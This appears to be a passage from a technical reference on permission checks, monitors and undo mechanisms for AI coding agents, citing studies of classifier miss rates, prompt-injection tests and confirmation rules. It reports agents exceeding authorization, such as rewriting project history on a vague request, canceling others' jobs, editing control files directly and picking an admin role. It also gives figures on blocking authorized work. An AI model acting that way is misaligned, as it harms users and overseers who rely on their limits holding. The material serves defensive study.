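| Hard block | No | Sending private data to an outside service |
| Soft block | Yes, if the user describes the exact action | Replacing a project's history on a server |
| Exception | Not needed, because it lifts a soft block | Installing software that the project already lists |

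The user can carry out a hard-blocked action only by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand. The built-in hard block covers data leaks. Most destructive actions fall under soft blocks, so a team that never wants an agent to delete its customer database has to add its own rule.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier finds such limits by rereading the conversation each time. If the harness shortens a long conversation and drops that message, the limit no longer applies. The company recommends a fixed rule in the settings for any limit that must be guaranteed.

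When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user. These limits matter because repeated attempts raise the chance that a dangerous action gets through. If each variation of the action had an independent 17% chance, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. The classifier's verdicts on similar calls are probably correlated, which would make these chances lower.

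During unattended runs, there may be nobody to ask. At launch, Claude Code ended such a run when the run reached the limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so the limit no longer caps the number of attempts.

### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent replaces the project's history on the server, which the user hadn't asked for. An earlier approval of a similar action can lead to the same error. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

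Models can follow permissions accurately when the permissions are explicit. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI reviewers on the same operation in different contexts, such as a refund under an active authorization and the same refund after someone had revoked the authorization. Two of the eight judged all 160 cases correctly. The reviewers had all the relevant evidence in writing, but an instruction such as "clean up the PR" leaves out which actions the user has authorized.

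### Fewer harms in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was rarer in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level the company tested.

The way Anthropic's safety systems selected these sessions could produce such a gap by itself. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and 60 in each contain serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally safe. This could happen if attempts the classifier blocks also get sessions flagged. The comparison favors auto mode, but since users also chose their own mode, it can't establish how much harm the classifier prevented. Randomly assigning users to the two modes and reviewing a random sample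 of all their sessions would give a much better estimate.

Anthropic also commissioned tests from two outside organizations. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions and shared some of those that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

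Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models. The models themselves ignored nearly all of the planted instructions, so auto mode's checks had little to block, and the test is weak evidence of how well they work.

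### The 81% miss rate on vague requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the classifier on a much harder task. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each simulated system contained items that the request covered and similar ones that it didn't, such as another person's job with almost the same name. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they could cover and how much was at stake.

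The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorized, and 115 of those ran, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

| Route | Unauthorized actions | Unauthorized actions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| File edits in the project folder, which the classifier doesn't review | 51 | 51 (100%) |
| Actions that the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 (70.3%) |

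The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 authorized actions it reviewed, or 31.9%. Overall, auto mode barely improved the results on these tasks. The agent safely completed 32.8% of them with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often edited the system's records directly, using a tool that auto mode assumes is safe and so doesn't check. Ji and colleagues found no sign that the agent was trying to evade the check. In their simulation, the list of jobs or stored files was a file in the project folder, so editing it had the same effect as running the command. Few real computing clusters work this way, so the 81% is probably too high for them. But many projects keep files in the project folder that control live systems, and restoring such a file with Git doesn't reverse what the system did in the meantime.

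The 70.3% is the better figure to compare with Anthropic's 17%, since it excludes actions that the classifier never reviewed. The remaining difference is largely due to the kind of danger involved. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, where many dangerous actions, such as a mass deletion, look dangerous. In AmPermBench, canceling a job was a routine action that was wrong only because the job belonged to someone else. The classifier often couldn't detect this because it doesn't receive tool results. Ji and colleagues warn against treating the two miss rates as contradictory.

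Higher stakes made the classifier stricter without making it much more accurate. When requests concerned production systems or other shared resources, its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the share of authorized actions that auto mode blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

The test used one agent model and ran each request once. An AI model labeled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model and added rules, including one against changes to a shared cluster that go beyond what the user named, so a new test might give a lower miss rate. Both miss rates also depend on how precisely users word their requests. A team whose users write "cancel job 4812" should expect fewer errors than one whose users write "those old jobs could use attention".

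### How Codex divides the work

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, relies more on a fixed boundary, a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. According to *Auto-review*, part of OpenAI's Codex documentation, a second agent reviews only the requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly requests to go beyond the sandbox. Actions that the sandbox already permits run without review.

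Codex's reviewer receives more than Claude Code's classifier does, including tool results and the messages the agent shows the user. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. This extra information could show who owns a job, but tool results could also expose the reviewer to planted instructions. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer may still refuse it.

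*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox permitted 9,280, and the automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user. People therefore had to answer three requests instead of 720.

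The reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases of overeager behavior. Auto mode missed 17%, but the two companies tested on different cases, so this doesn't show that the reviewer is better. The reviewer also missed 0.7% of prompt injection attacks that ran malicious code, stole secrets or uploaded data. The miss rate rose to 9.8% when OpenAI also counted destructive deletions and tampering with data, although Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional misses too minor to block.

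In the tests by Trajectory Labs, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Auto-review appears to have stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. However, Anthropic commissioned the tests and notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

A sandbox limits how far an agent's damage can spread, but it doesn't protect what is inside it. If the only copy of a file is in a folder that Codex is allowed to change, Codex can delete that file without review.

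### Fixed rules or a judging model

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) doubts that an AI model should be the main protection. He objects that AI-based protections against prompt injection are "non-deterministic by nature" and prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. Anthropic's launch announcement, also titled *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using the feature in isolated environments too.

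A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same input, so a team can test it, and an attacker gains nothing by repeating a request. A model can answer the same input differently. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) put the same calls to auto mode twice, and the verdicts agreed for 95.4% of them.

Rules are also more accurate than a model wherever someone can state a permission precisely, so a team that already has such rules gains nothing by asking a model to imitate them. Jing and colleagues gave three models 1,215 requests from systems that decide access by formal rules. The best model matched the rules on 99.1% of the requests, while the weakest approved 261 of the 448 that the rules forbade. A second AI reviewer, added after the best model, caught its one wrong approval but also refused 171 requests that the rules allowed.

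The reply is that many permissions are hard to state precisely. Software can enforce a 500-euro limit on refunds, but a fixed rule can't judge whether a customer's complaint justifies one. People also respond to strict rules by loosening them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which permits almost anything. They accept that a reviewing model "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", meaning it gives up predictable answers to take context into account.

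Sharma and colleagues compared auto mode with four research systems on 97 everyday tasks, such as adjusting a rent payment. For each task, they generated calls that the agent didn't need to make and recorded which ones each system would allow. They weighted the calls by harm, so an irreversible action affecting money or other people counted 27 times as much as a needless read. They also measured how many fewer tasks an agent completed with each system in place. These results are for Claude Sonnet 5 as the deciding model:

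| System | How it decides | Unneeded access allowed, weighted by harm | Drop in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | A model judges each call | 30% | 3.4 points |
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call | 8% | 11.3 points |
| Progent | Software enforces rules that a model writes for the task and updates | 10% | None |
| CaMeL | Software enforces a model's plan and tracks where data came from | 9% | 21.6 points |
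| AC4A | Software enforces rules that a model writes once per task | 11% | 35.1 points |

Auto mode allowed the most unneeded access, partly because it is meant to block dangerous calls, not every unnecessary one. Its score also covers fewer calls, because the researchers had to prompt its agent to make each one and it didn't always do so. Combining rules with a model can provide both safety and convenience, but it doesn't always. Progent and AC4A each enforced rules written by a model, and Progent did well on both measures while AC4A lost about a third of the tasks.

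Both approaches can fail when a command runs code that its text doesn't show, as `python3 setup.py` does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several checks on 682 programming tasks. Harm occurred in 19.7% with no check, 15.0% with a checker based mainly on fixed rules, and 14.8% with auto mode. The study used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so the auto mode result is evidence about the design and not about Anthropic's own model.

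Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed environment and gives a model a report of what changed. With Caper, harm fell to 6.7%. In a second set of tasks, the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. It occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper and 62.7% with auto mode. In matching tasks with a harmless tool, Caper wrongly blocked only 1%. When the same model had to predict the effects without the report, it prevented about as much harm but wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. But a trial run can't show every effect. It can reveal that a command tries to send an email, but not how the recipient will react.

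A team can use fixed rules for limits it can state exactly and a model for decisions that depend on context. The order of the two checks matters because a limit that a model can waive is only as reliable as the model. In Claude Code, a user's fixed prohibitions apply before the classifier runs, and the classifier can't override them.

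## Can irreversible actions be made reversible?

People and automated checks let some dangerous actions through. A team can limit the harm by delaying when actions take effect or making them reversible. The table lists seven ways to do this, roughly from strongest to weakest. Keeping a mistake out of the live system is usually better than repairing it afterwards, because by then people outside may already have reacted to it.

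| Technique | Effect on the commit point | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Working on a copy | Moves it to when someone transfers the result to the live system | Keeping the copy realistic, current and sealed off |
| Previewing effects | Leaves it in place, but shows the likely result first | Extra time, and the preview may be incomplete |
| Staging: holding finished changes until someone releases them | Moves it to the release | Others have to wait, and their work may conflict with the held changes |
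| Delaying a send | Moves it to the end of the delay | Every message arrives late, including the urgent ones |
| Marking records as deleted | Moves it to the later, real erasure | Storage, and every program must ignore the marked records |
| Keeping snapshots out of the agent's reach | Leaves it in place, but makes the old state recoverable until the snapshot expires | Storage, and a restore can lose newer work |
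| Compensation | Leaves it in place | Fees, and others may already have reacted |

Suppose the shop wants its agent to delete 300 inactive customers. A preview might list the customers but leave out the connected systems that will also delete their copies of the records. The data can also change between the preview and the deletion, so the software should delete exactly the listed records instead of repeating the search.

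A delay helps only if someone checks the action before it takes effect. If the shop holds a newsletter for 15 minutes and nobody reads it, any mistake in it still reaches all 50,000 customers.

If the shop marks the customers' records as deleted, it can restore them by removing the mark, as long as the agent's credential doesn't permit permanent erasure. But the shop can't keep marked records forever. European law generally gives a company one month to respond to a customer's request for erasure.

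A snapshot is a saved copy of a system at one moment. It has to be kept out of the agent's reach, unlike the backups that PocketOS's founder believed had disappeared along with the database. Restoring only part of a system may leave its parts mismatched, so *Planarian* (2026) describes software that saves and restores an agent's local files and remote data together.

### A booking that fails at the third step

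The standard method for organizing compensation comes from database research. Garcia-Molina and Salem's *SAGAS* (1987) proposed splitting a long database operation into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga, so that it wouldn't hold up shorter operations. Either every transaction in the saga succeeds, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the ones that have already finished.

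Suppose an agent books a trip as a saga of three transactions, T1 to T3. T1 and T2 have compensating transactions, C1 and C2.

1. T1 books a flight for 300 euros. The airline charges 50 euros for cancellation.
2. T2 reserves a hotel room with free cancellation.
3. T3 tries to book a train, but it is sold out. This step changed nothing, so it needs no compensation.
4. C2 cancels the hotel.
5. C1 cancels the flight, and the airline refunds 250 euros.

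In general, if step *j* fails, the system runs C*j*−1, C*j*−2 and so on back to C1. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

The customer isn't left with half a trip but has lost 50 euros. Because each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, the hotel may also have turned away another guest while it held the room. If the agent had tried the train first and the flight last, the customer would have lost nothing when the train was sold out. A saga should therefore put the steps that are hardest to undo last, if the steps can be done in that order.

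*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this method to groups of agents. The software records each step's inputs and results, how to compensate for it, and which other steps depend on it. Separate agents with short instructions check the plan, and a failed check triggers the compensation.

The paper works through a travel booking in detail, but its experiments used four scheduling problems. In one, a family must coordinate airport pickups with a Thanksgiving dinner. After a flight delay, Claude 3.7 produced a plan that left the oven unattended, which the instructions prohibited. In another, a traffic accident disrupted the trips before a wedding. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled this correctly, but they also describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible.

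No agent booked or canceled anything in these tests, so they show whether the software keeps track of constraints, not whether its compensation works. The experiments also date from March 2025, and newer models may lose track of fewer constraints.

Kang and colleagues later tested a simplified method based on SagaLLM in their customer service simulations. Average task reward rose in seven of the 18 model-domain combinations and fell in the other 11, sometimes only slightly. For both of the models that had scored highest overall without the method, reward fell in all three domains. These results give no reason to expect that adding compensation will generally make an agent more useful.

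### Repairs that an agent can take back

Undo has better experimental support in cloud computing, where software can often record and restore a system's settings. In *STRATUS* (2025), Chen, Pan and colleagues describe a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help. The software measures how badly a service is doing:

severity = *w*₁ × active alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × lost capacity

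The weights *w* are positive numbers that reflect how much each kind of problem matters. The software records the current state before each repair attempt, which can include at most 20 commands. If severity is higher afterwards, an undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the most recent. Otherwise, the changes stay.

In one example, the agent shuts down every running copy of a program, installs a faulty version and starts it again, which raises the severity from 15 to 30. The undo agent then restores the old version, and the severity returns to 15.

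The software rejects commands that it can't undo, or replaces them with reversible ones. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems. It solved nine when it could undo a failed attempt and try again, three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. So retrying helped little unless the agent could first undo its failed repair. The full system cost an average of 88 cents and took about 14 minutes per problem, compared with 16 cents and just over a minute for a single attempt.

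Thirteen problems is a small sample, and all came from a simulated cloud. The system solved nine of a second set of 18 problems, but Chen and colleagues note that in eight problems it took advantage of faults that disappeared after a restart. Real faults often persist after one. Some companies report using agents for cloud operations in production, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the research, notes that these reports all come from the operators that built the agents.

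The promise that severity won't end higher than it began depends on exact undo and on only one agent making changes at a time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult, especially when a service interacts with the outside world. The promise also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In the example, customers couldn't use the program while it was shut down, and restoring the old version doesn't recover the orders lost in that time.

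### When going back repeats a payment

Many harnesses can save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's conversation and working state, and return to it after an error. This restores the agent's earlier state but doesn't undo its actions in outside systems. The agent may then repeat actions it took after the checkpoint because it no longer has a record of them.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob. The agent attaches a new reference number so that the bank can recognize duplicates. After the payment, a service that Bob controls returns a faulty receipt that crashes the agent, and the harness restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent tries again, but the model generates a different reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment and Bob gets $1,000 in total.

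The researchers reproduced this with Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. The researchers also found reports of repeated actions or similar problems in 12 agent frameworks.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a used approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token for the job. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to a checkpoint from before it used the token and tells it to delete someone else's data. Both attempts of this kind succeeded when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but the server refused every attempt when it kept a record of used tokens.

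Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent requested the same payment again, it would receive the recorded result without paying again. If it requested a different payment, the software would block it until the agent explicitly started a new branch of work. They haven't built this yet, and the model could make mistakes too. A later paper, *Resume Means Resume* (2026), tests how five frameworks behave when they resume and provides a fix for the software that stores checkpoints.

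If a service already checks for duplicates, a simpler precaution is to have the harness derive the reference number from the order number instead of letting the model generate one. A restored agent would then send the same number, and the bank would recognize the duplicate.

Such checks can help agents recover when a reply is lost. In *UndoBench* (2026), Sah, Sah and colleagues cut the connection after a simulated service had made a change but before it could confirm it. They tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 and counted only tasks that the agents could complete without this fault. Agents that simply retried recovered in 21% of trials. Adding reference numbers raised this to just 33%, because only some of the services checked them. When every service did, the agents recovered in 97% of trials and caused no duplicates.

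Reference numbers didn't help when a multi-step change stopped halfway. In four such tasks, agents that retried never recovered, with or without the numbers. Sah and colleagues didn't test sagas or faults during compensation, so it's unclear how often an agent would leave a trip half-canceled.

### What a restore can erase

Waghmare and Sufi, who proposed the classes R0 to R4, also tested whether common ways of undoing an action work. In their file experiment, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases a colleague then edited it too. They compared three ways to remove the agent's edit:

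| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | File left as it was | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work erased | File left as it was | File left as it was |

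The results were the same for all four test files. A three-way merge compares the file from before the agent's edit, the file from just after it and the current file to separate the agent's changes from later ones. If the edits overlap, a person has to decide which words to keep. For shared files, this is safer than restoring a snapshot.

Undoing an agent's commit in Git can also remove later work from the project's history. One common method moves the history back by one step, so if a colleague has made another commit since, it removes the colleague's commit and leaves the agent's. In the tests, the colleague's file remained on disk, but someone would have to notice the problem and commit the file again. When the agent's commit had completed a merge, undoing it restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress.

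In SQLite, a widely used database program, deleting a table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone had added since. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a recovery test that compared only those two states would have passed. Reversing a changed value worked better when the command first checked that the agent's value was still there and did nothing if someone had changed it since.

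The researchers also tested whether unsaved text comes back after an agent closes a browser tab. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. Text came back in every browser if the page had saved each change locally. The browsers were set up differently, so the experiment doesn't show that Safari itself caused the difference, but a team shouldn't assume that closing a tab is harmless.

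Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular weaknesses, and the edits happened one after another. The results show that these failures can occur, but not how often.

### A file system that holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of file damage, built a file system called YoloFS that combines several of these techniques. When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately. The agent works with the changed version, but the real file stays as it was until the user accepts the change, which the agent can't do itself.

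YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files that changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. Restoring a snapshot can't undo reading a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. The rule applies to the file's location, so the agent can't get around it by using a different command.

The researchers gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. For example, one supposed code formatter also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the damage went through in ten tasks, and in the other the agent asked the user first. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the remaining three, it accepted the damage as part of the job, as when a deployment script deleted the source code. The real files were still safe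 because the changes were waiting for the user's review.

On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS (99%) as without it (98%), and the average number of approval requests per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. Reading and writing a one-gigabyte file was at most 2% slower than normal.

The main gap in the YoloFS evaluation is that a script stood in for the user, so nobody tested whether people would catch damage that the agent accepted. The 11 test projects had at most 41 lines of code, and a deleted folder would be much easier to miss in a list of 400 changed files. YoloFS also holds back only changes to files, so if a command sends an email or a payment, it goes out at once.

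### Where undo runs out

No technique can recall information once someone has read it. The shop can sometimes make the information useless, for instance by changing a leaked password, but it can't do that with a customer's medical details. Only techniques that act before the commit point can prevent the harm from such disclosures.

Compensation is also an action and may need its own approval. Canceling the flight costs 50 euros, and the customer may not get the seat back if the cancellation was a mistake. The customer might have preferred to keep the flight and rent a car instead of taking the train. The agent could ask before canceling, but the free cancellation period for the hotel might end while it waits. The customer could instead approve a limit on cancellation fees when approving the trip.

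An undo procedure may also fail the first time someone needs it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, finds that researchers often describe ways to roll back an agent's work but almost never measure how effective those methods are. A useful test should include later work by someone else. A tester lets the agent make a mistake on dummy data, has a colleague make a correct change, and then reverses the mistake. The test passes only if the mistake is gone and the colleague's change remains.

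### Does easy undo make people careless?

People who know they can undo a mistake may check less carefully. None of the studies above tested this. The agents in STRATUS used undo heavily, retrying at least once in more than 80% of problems, but the system was designed to work that way.

Road safety researchers have studied whether protection makes people less careful. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers responded to mandatory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which offset its benefits. But in 2003 Cohen and Einav studied seat belt laws and found no significant evidence that wearing a belt made people drive less carefully. Approving an agent's changes is a very different task, so neither result settles whether people review those changes less carefully when they can undo them.

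The more mistakes undo can reverse, the more careless people would have to become to cancel out its benefit. If undo fully reverses 90% of mistakes, people would have to let through ten times as many before permanent losses returned to their old level. If it reverses only half, twice as many would be enough.

The calculation assumes that people are careless only about actions they can undo. If they get used to accepting file changes without reading them and then approve emails the same way, adding undo for files could increase the harm from emails. A team could test for this by planting known errors in both kinds of request before and after introducing undo, and comparing how many its staff catch.

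## Where should confirmation be required?

Sending an email can't be undone, and both people and automated checks miss some dangerous actions. A team therefore has to choose the few actions that are worth a person's attention. AI companies and governments have already made such choices, often by naming types of action.

### What companies and regulators require

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a browser for the user. The company trained it to ask permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as a purchase, and to refuse bank transfers. For some tasks, including sending email, the user also had to keep watching while the agent worked. All of this depends on the model following its training. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, asked for confirmation in about 92% of the test cases that called for it.

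In December 2025, Google described similar rules for the agent in its Chrome browser. The agent asks before it completes a purchase, sends a message, signs in with a saved password or opens certain sensitive sites, such as a bank's. Google also offers developers a model that operates a computer and can mark an action as needing confirmation. Google's terms forbid developers from skipping the confirmation.

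Anthropic relies more on automation. It says the classifier in Claude Code targets actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". The agent often finds another route without asking anyone. In October 2026 the company announced that automated review would become the default in most of its Claude apps. Users can still set rules for particular actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* gives the example of someone who always lets the agent read a calendar but requires approval before it sends an invitation.

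Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is meant to keep humans in meaningful control and will guide model development from 2027. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that it bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. THE Journal adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule. These provisions cover what happens when someone steps in, but they don't specify which actions need approval.

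Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government published in January 2026, advises organizations to require human approval in three cases. These are high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments or permanent deletions, and unusual behavior, such as an agent opening a database outside its job. The framework also warns about approval fatigue and recommends checking whether human oversight still works.

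Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is legally binding, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A shop's support agent would not normally count. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. The Article requires confirmation only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

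| Rules | Reversibility | Blast radius | Oversight latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Implied by "real-world consequences" | Not used | The user must watch some tasks |
| Google's Chrome agent | Implied by the choice of actions | Not used | The user can take over |
| Anthropic's auto mode | Explicit | Partly, through "destructive" and "outside your environment" | Little used, since the check runs before the action |
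| Microsoft's draft code | Not in the reported provisions | Not in the reported provisions | Models must accept shutdown |
| Singapore's framework | Explicit | Explicit, through limits on the agent's access | Monitoring, and a way to take the agent offline |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | People must be able to reverse the output | Only indirectly, since oversight must match the risk | A stop button |

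Blast radius is the property these rules use least. A list of action types groups an email to one customer with an email to 50,000, so an employee would get the same confirmation request for both. A correction to 5,000 addresses might not be on the list, because each edit is easy to reverse.

### Approve, intervene or withhold

One position is that a person should approve every irreversible action. The best argument for it is that such actions are rare. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a run of 1,000 calls would produce about eight requests, few enough for someone to read each one properly. Under this rule, the team also has a record of who made each decision and doesn't have to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, which nobody knows for a new agent.

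But irreversible actions cluster in certain jobs. Every email the shop's agent sends is irreversible. In the best of the four request designs that Hossain and colleagues tested, the median review time was 33 seconds. If the agent sends 300 emails a day, an employee working at that pace would need almost three hours to review them. The employee's attention would probably fade long before then, and most of the emails would be order updates that could do little harm.

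Anthropic argues instead that people should be in a position to intervene. jc-aiwiki, a third-party site of notes, quotes the company's warning that requirements to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents that work alone for long stretches, so it has a commercial interest in this view. But users' behavior supports part of it, because an approval requirement doesn't protect people who switch it off. Anthropic reports that in June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and that many of these permissions allowed practically anything.

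The agent can also initiate an intervention. On very complex tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask the user a question more than twice as often as the user interrupts it, according to a summary in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. Users can also approve a whole plan at the start and interrupt while the agent carries it out. Anthropic finds that users usually most want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy.

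Intervention works only against harm that builds up over several steps, so it is no answer to a single call that deletes a database.

The third position is to withhold the capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not grow with its abilities. It also cites Mitchell and colleagues' stronger claim that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the error by comparing warning systems.

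A team can accept the argument for a single tool, and withhold that tool, without accepting it for agents in general. A check that catches 89% of dangerous calls lets 11% through, whereas an agent can't misuse a tool or credential it can't reach. This protection doesn't depend on anyone staying alert, and a planted instruction can't make the agent use a tool it doesn't have. However, the team loses the useful work the tool would have done, and if that loss is large, employees may get around the restriction by giving the agent a broader tool. Training an agent to refuse an action, as OpenAI did with bank transfers, is weaker protection than withholding the credential.

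### A rule for one gate

The choice between these positions depends on how likely an error is, how much it would cost and how well the gate works. The following rule combines the three. It is this reference's own proposal, not an established result. A gate is worth having when:

**chance of error × unrecoverable loss × catch rate > cost of the interruption + attention taken from other requests**

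The unrecoverable loss is what remains after any undo or refund. If the shop can usually get back 150 euros of a mistaken 200-euro payment, the unrecoverable loss is 50 euros. For an action that gives the agent more access, the loss includes any loss the new access would make possible. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught the mismatch.

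The catch rate is the share of errors the gate stops. This example assumes that 1% of the shop agent's actions are wrong and uses the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, 13.6% for a person and 89% for the classifier. For a refund that would lose 200 euros if wrong, a person saves 0.01 × 200 × 0.136 = 0.27 euros per request on average, and the classifier saves 1.78 euros. If an employee costs 40 euros an hour, ten seconds of reading costs about 0.11 euros.

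| Wrong action | Unrecoverable loss | Saved by a person alone | Saved by an automated check alone | Added by a person after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 200 euros | 0.27 euros | 1.78 euros | 0.01 euros |
| Email to all customers | 50,000 euros | 68 euros | 445 euros | 2.85 euros |

The last column matters most for deciding where to require confirmation. In both rows, either gate alone is worth ten seconds of work. But once the shop has the automated check, also asking a person about the refund costs eleven cents to save one. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, the classifier let 116 through, and testers refused only six of those, or about 0.6% of all the dangerous commands. At that rate, a person's extra ten seconds are worth it only when the loss exceeds about 1,950 euros.

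That threshold is rough because it is based on only six errors, and anything from about 900 to 5,300 euros would fit the data. It is also inversely proportional to the error rate, so if only one action in 1,000 is wrong, it rises to about 19,500 euros. A team can roughly estimate its own error rate by reviewing completed work. If 300 randomly chosen refunds contain no mistakes, the true rate is probably below 1%.

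The catch rates are even less certain because they come from coding commands. An employee comparing a refund with the price of the order may do much better than a tester looking at a line of code. The classifier may do worse, since it stopped only about 30% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed in Ji and colleagues' test, where users made vague requests. At that rate, it would save 0.60 euros on the 200-euro refund.

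Ten seconds is also a low estimate. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took between 16.3 and 38.6 seconds, depending on what the request showed, which would cost 0.18 to 0.43 euros at the same wage. The slower designs were still worth the time. If people caught errors as often in the shop as they did in the study, the shortest request would save 0.90 euros on a 200-euro refund and cost 0.18, while the best design would save 1.52 and cost 0.37. The shop should expect lower savings from both, since half of the requests in the study were unsafe and participants knew their task was to review them.

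An automated check takes computing time, and when it blocks a harmless action, someone has to deal with the block. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto over several months. It presents this as evidence that the check is useful, but doesn't report how many of the blocks were mistaken.

### The attention that a request uses up

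The second drawback in the rule is that each request may make people less likely to catch dangerous commands later. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the decline were steady and the requests caused it, each request would lower the catch rate for later ones by about 0.24 percentage points.

Suppose an employee approves refunds all morning and then has to approve the newsletter. If the newsletter has a 1% chance of causing a 50,000 euro loss, the expected loss is 500 euros. If each refund request reduces the employee's attention by 0.24%, it increases the expected loss from the newsletter by 1.20 euros, which is more than the 0.27 euros the request saves. The real decline may not be steady, and a break may restore the employee's attention, but asking for confirmation of low-stakes actions can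 make high-stakes ones less safe.

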